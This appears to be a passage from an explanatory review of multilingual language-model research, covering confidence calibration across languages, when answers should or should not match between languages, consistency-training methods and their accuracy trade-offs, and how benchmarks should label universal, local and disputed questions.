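Abstaining more often is not an improvement if the model also rejects questions it could answer. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested this with solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt warned that some problems might have no solution, models adapted to French or Greek abstained most in that language, on both solvable and unsolvable problems.

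### What has been tested on current commercial models

Most of the evidence on calibration comes from open models, and the evidence on wording comes from models that are now old:

| Study | What it tested | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and colleagues | confident phrases and reliance on them | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | abstention after feedback | GPT-4o, ChatGPT, Aya-13B |
| Terranova and colleagues | all three kinds of confidence | 23 open models, up to 32 billion parameters |
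| Du and colleagues | probabilities for fixed options | 25 open models, 26 to 57 billion |
| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues | confidence in earlier layers | open models, mostly 7 to 14 billion |
| Grimbly | abstention in African languages | open models, 1.5 to 32 billion |
| Duwal | agreement between languages | open models, 2 to 27 billion |

One exception is *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested current models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity in 51 languages. The models sorted 1,000 short requests, such as "hey siri what's the time", into 59 categories and gave each category a probability, rather than writing chat answers. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna sorted that request correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese, but gave the correct category probabilities of 98, 52 and 30 percent respectively.

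An application that acts only above 90 percent would handle the English request and pass the other two to a person. Among requests that a model sorted correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed this cut-off more often, by an average of 9 to 12 points. In every language, at most about 8 percent of the requests that passed were sorted incorrectly.

In most other languages, gpt-6-luna was less accurate than in English and correspondingly less confident, so more of its right answers fell below the cut-off. ECE did not reveal this, because the model was about as well calibrated in other languages as in English. Translating the requests into English beforehand reduced the gap to about 1 point.

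## Whether a chatbot should give the same answer in every language

Checking a chatbot's answer by whether it agrees across languages makes sense only if the right answer is the same in all of them. Ethanol boils at about 78 °C at normal air pressure, so a chatbot that gives different temperatures in two languages must be wrong at least once. But the number to call for an ambulance is 911 in the United States and 112 in Germany, so a chatbot that gives 911 in English and 112 in German may be right both times.

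A consistency score treats the two questions alike. In the table, the English speaker is assumed to live in the United States and the German speaker in Germany.

| Question | English answer | German answer | Consistency score | Who gets a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling point of ethanol | 78 °C | 78 °C | match | nobody |
| Boiling point of ethanol | 78 °C | 87 °C | mismatch | the German speaker |
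| Boiling point of ethanol | 87 °C | 87 °C | match | both |
| Ambulance number | 911 | 112 | mismatch | nobody |
| Ambulance number | 911 | 911 | match | the German speaker |

Suppose a test has 80 questions like the first and 20 like the second. A model that gives every user the right answer for where they live has a consistency score of 80 percent, while one that gives everyone the American answer scores 100 percent but gives the German speaker the wrong answer to 20 questions.

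### The arguments on each side

The two views conflict most openly in medicine. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) found that most multilingual medical tests translate questions and answers from one language and count any departure from the original answer as an error. Defenders of this approach argue that medical knowledge, such as how a drug works in the body, doesn't depend on language, and that wrong health advice can be fatal.

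Other medical advice, like the ambulance number, varies by country. Cancer screening guidelines differ between countries, and doctors in the United States and in German-speaking countries use different tools to estimate the risk of fractures from osteoporosis. Bui and colleagues also describe a chatbot that answered Indian women's questions about reproductive health. Its dietary advice lost points on HealthBench, a test whose grading rules reflect Western practice, for not matching a list of fish sold in the United States.

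Bui and colleagues then asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between two statements: that language should not influence a medical answer, or that the answer should reflect the medical approaches of the culture whose language the user speaks. Sixty-one percent of language-technology researchers and 54 percent of medical professionals chose the first statement, but only 19 percent of anthropologists did. Among medical professionals, support for it ranged from 43 percent in the United States to 65 percent in Germany.

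The answer to the ambulance question should depend on the patient's country, but neither statement includes that view. Someone who holds it could reasonably have picked either statement, so the split doesn't show that professionals disagree about any particular medical question. Bui and colleagues also found no study that tested which approach helps users more.

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* argues that advice should be equally good in every language. It found that models gave culturally different answers even to general requests for advice when only the language changed. Advice can differ between languages and still be equally good, but someone has to check that the differences suit the user.

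### How consistency training works

Developers can train a model to give the same answers in different languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, devised a method called direct consistency optimization. It needs translated questions with a list of possible answers, but no answer key:

1. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer in each language.
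2. For each answer, the program multiplies the probabilities from the two languages, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.
3. Training moves the model towards these combined probabilities in both languages.

In symbols, for languages A and B:

new probability in A ∝ old probability in A × (old probability in B)^β

Here β sets how much the other language counts. With β = 1 and invented starting probabilities, the training aims for these results:

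| Question | Possible answer | English before (%) | German before (%) | Both after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling point of ethanol | 78 °C | 80 | 40 | 73 |
| Boiling point of ethanol | 87 °C | 20 | 60 | 27 |
| Ambulance number | 911 | 90 | 20 | 69 |
| Ambulance number | 112 | 10 | 80 | 31 |

The training corrects the boiling point in the model's German answer because the model assigned higher confidence to its English answer. For the same reason, the training replaces the correct German ambulance number with the American one.

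On translated academic questions, the method improved consistency in all five models in Liu and colleagues' main results. Accuracy outside English rose by 0.5 to 8.5 points. They explain the gains by showing that a model tends to be less certain when it is wrong, so the language with the right answer usually prevails.

The gains depend on which language's answers change to match the other's. In one experiment, a model was trained on English and Swahili with three settings of β. The consistency score, which compares how the model ranks the possible answers in the two languages, started at 49.4.

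| Which language gives way | Change in English accuracy (points) | Change in Swahili accuracy (points) | Consistency score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | −4.8 | +2.3 | 59.2 |
| Mostly English | −11.7 | +0.2 | 59.5 |
| Mostly Swahili | slightly up | +4.2 | 56.6 |

The version with the highest consistency score also lost the most accuracy, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the worst of the three models. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between languages and cultures.

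### Comparing training methods on PolyFact

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared several training methods on the same facts. They took 100,113 candidate facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into four-option questions in 12 languages, including Bengali and Swahili. After checking, they kept 58,807. They dropped questions about genre, birthplace and country of origin because a quarter or more of those they sampled were ambiguous.

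Most questions in PolyFact should therefore be universal, but a few may not be. It includes questions about which continent a place is on, although the researchers found a fifth of their sample ambiguous. Many schools in Latin America teach that America is a single continent, so a Spanish answer could differ from an English one and still be correct.

An early version of the dataset shows how a model could be consistent across languages without knowing the facts. A program can always pick the option most often correct in other questions, and this method works in every language. It scored 70 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Replacing the wrong options lowered the program's score to 29 percent.

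They compared five kinds of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model each question with its right answer, in one language at a time, and makes that answer more probable.
- Direct consistency training combines the probabilities from different languages, as in the ethanol example.
- CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as a guide for the other languages.
- In reinforcement learning with pooled rewards, the model answers each question in all 12 languages, eight times over. Each round earns 1 point per right answer, loses half a point for any reply that isn't one of the options, and gains a bonus point if all 12 answers are right. Training then favours the rounds that score above average for that fact.
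- Further pretraining has the model read about 235 million tokens of text, mostly transcripts of talks, with translations side by side.

The experiments used OLMo 2, trained mostly on English text, and Qwen2.5, trained on many languages. Both models have 7 billion parameters. The table's column for four-option questions covers the nine high-resource languages. The last column covers seven languages and comes from KLAR, a separate test in which models write the answer themselves. The figures for trained models are the published starting scores plus the published changes.

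| Model and training | Right, four options (%) | Right in all 12 languages (%) | Wrong in all 12 languages (%) | Right, no options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, no extra training | 46.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 25.9 |
| Direct consistency training | 47.6 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
| CM-Align | 49.8 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 33.0 |
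| Further pretraining | 46.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5, no extra training | 54.2 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 47.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.1 | 8.7 | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| Direct consistency training | 59.4 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 47.1 |
| CM-Align | 57.1 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 53.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 57.1 |
| Further pretraining | 49.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 38.9 |

No method was best on every measure, largely because each one trains a different skill. Supervised fine-tuning was best at picking the right option, which is what it trains a model to do. Direct consistency training led to the most facts being answered correctly in every language, but it also increased the number answered wrongly in every language. This method only shifts probability among the listed options, which may be why it didn't help Qwen2.5 write its own answers.

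Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers during training, gave Qwen2.5 its best results on KLAR. It also raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 8 points in ten languages left out of training. CM-Align worked better for OLMo 2, probably because English was by far that model's strongest language and therefore a good guide for the others.

Further pretraining lowered both models' scores on KLAR. OLMo 2's score on the four-option questions hardly changed, so von Rad and colleagues think the extra text disrupted how the model writes answers without removing its knowledge.

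They also conclude that inconsistency comes less from missing knowledge than from unreliable access to it. But before reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 often replied with random numbers, the word "what" or a mixture of languages, and their error analysis suggests that most of its improvement came simply from giving fewer such replies.

Even with the best method, Qwen2.5 got only about 12 percent of facts right in all 12 languages. This measure is strict, since a mistake in one language makes the whole fact count as wrong. *MMA-ASIA* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, also found that consistency fell sharply as it counted more languages. OLMo 2 started with 26 to 28 percent accuracy in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Japanese, barely better than guessing, so it had little knowledge in those languages to make consistent.

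### What alignment costs in local answers

PolyFact can't show whether such training makes a model worse at local questions. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, measured both effects in Gemma 3 12B, using six languages other than English. For each alignment method, they calculated two changes:

transfer = accuracy on academic questions after alignment − accuracy before

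localisation = accuracy on local questions after alignment − accuracy before

The local questions came from BLEnD, a test about everyday life in different countries. The researchers removed the country names, so the model had to infer the country from the language.

| Alignment method | Academic questions (%) | Local questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| Training on translated instructions | 59.7 | 46.9 |
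| Training to prefer answers in the question's language | 60.8 | 44.3 |
| Training to give translations similar representations | 61.2 | 45.0 |
| Steering towards English, without training | 59.1 | 47.0 |

Every method raised the academic score and lowered the local one, and the two methods that raised the academic score most also lowered the local score most. The three kinds of training also made the model more likely to choose an answer associated with the United States or Britain.

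Steering means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state while it answers. To steer towards local answers, Han and colleagues averaged the model's internal states for questions that named a country, then subtracted the average for the same questions without the country. Adding this difference at layer 28 of 48 raised the original model's local score by almost 8 points, to 55.3 percent, without lowering its academic score. At layer 20, the local score rose by only 1 point.

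Steering towards English worked best at layer 20, so the researchers combined the two. The original model then scored 59.4 percent on academic questions and 55.4 percent on local ones. With the same steering, the model trained to prefer answers in the question's language scored 50.9 percent on local questions, which is above the original model's unsteered score but 4.5 points below its steered one. Han and colleagues infer that alignment suppresses some local knowledge and permanently erases some. The 4.5-point gap is weak evidence of erasure, since a different kind of steering might recover more.

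The test also accepts answers from only one country per language, such as Spain for Spanish and Algeria for Arabic. A Spanish answer that is right for Mexico but not for Spain therefore counts as wrong. Some of the measured loss could come from the model sometimes answering for a different country that shares the language.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, offer another reason not to make every language follow English. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages and English on general questions and on local ones that named the country. On the general questions, the models did better in English. To find out whether the local language helps a model recall local facts, the researchers subtracted that general difference:

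knowledge gap = (local language − English, on local questions) − (local language − English, on general questions)

The average difference for Chinese was 0.92 (0.48 − (−0.44)) on a scale that adjusts for question difficulty. The result favoured the local language in 98 percent of the highlighted combinations of model and language.

Translation errors may have inflated the knowledge gap. The general questions were translated from English, so errors could have lowered scores in the local languages. Errors in the English versions of the local questions could likewise have lowered English scores, although native speakers removed poor translations of those questions.

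### Whether language shows where a user lives

A user's language is a good guide to their location only for some languages. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 44 questions in 12 languages, without naming a country. Asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, one model replied "911", which is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain. The researchers collected answers for 20 countries with many Spanish speakers, but for only one with many Japanese speakers.

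The models' Spanish answers fitted Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States more often than expected, and Honduras and Bolivia less often. Across languages, answers tended to fit a country more often if it had more speakers of the language.

In languages other than English, 50 percent of replies included the American answer, compared with the 26 percent expected because some countries share that answer. But the model replaced the local answer with the American one in only 6.5 percent of replies. In 17.5 percent, it gave the right local answer and added the American one. For example, one reply to a Korean question about the international dialling code listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Such a list isn't an error if each code is labelled with its country, and it may be the best reply when the user's location is unknown.

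Models can often give the local answer but don't until the user mentions the country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered in Japanese that pumpkins are orange, but correctly answered that they are green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Across seven models, now outdated, accuracy was usually more than 10 points higher for English questions that began with "I live in" and the country than for questions in the local language without that hint. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or city, closed much of the gap. However, naming the country also made the models' stories more stereotyped.

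A chatbot can misjudge where a person is from their language, even if that language is spoken mainly in one country. A Japanese tourist in Berlin needs to call 112 for an ambulance, not Japan's 119. It is safer for the chatbot to use the person's location, if it has permission, or to ask. In an emergency, it should give the most likely number first and say which country it is for. An answer that names the country, such as "Call 112 in Germany or 911 in the United States", is correct in every language, so the chatbot can be both consistent and useful.

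### What a benchmark has to record

A consistency score can count as a measure of error only if the benchmark records what kind of answer each question has:

| Kind of question | Example | What to record | When a difference between languages is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | the boiling point of ethanol | the right answer, with accepted units and wording | always, unless only the units or wording differ |
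| Local | the number for an ambulance | the right answer for each country and the date it was checked | when both versions name the same country |
| Disputed | which country Crimea belongs to | the main positions and who holds them | when the chatbot presents different positions as settled fact |

Bui and colleagues found no medical benchmark that separates questions whose answers should match across languages from those whose answers may differ. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) comes close to a suitable labelling system, but it labels pairs of answers instead of questions. It uses a language model to sort the pairs into four categories: no discrepancy, contradiction, cultural discrepancy and not enough information. In a benchmark, people who know the countries concerned would need to check such labels, because a model that applies American answers everywhere could mislabel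 a local question.

Most local questions can be used in a consistency test if they name the country. For example, "What number do I call for an ambulance in Germany?" should get the same answer in Hindi as in English. Without the country, the question instead tests whether the chatbot guesses a location, asks for one or explains that the answer varies.

Without such labels, a consistency score can't show whether a model's answers differ because it knows less about a subject or because it is adapting them to each language. Mishra and colleagues found that models were more consistent across languages in science and mathematics than in culturally sensitive subjects, and either explanation could account for the difference.
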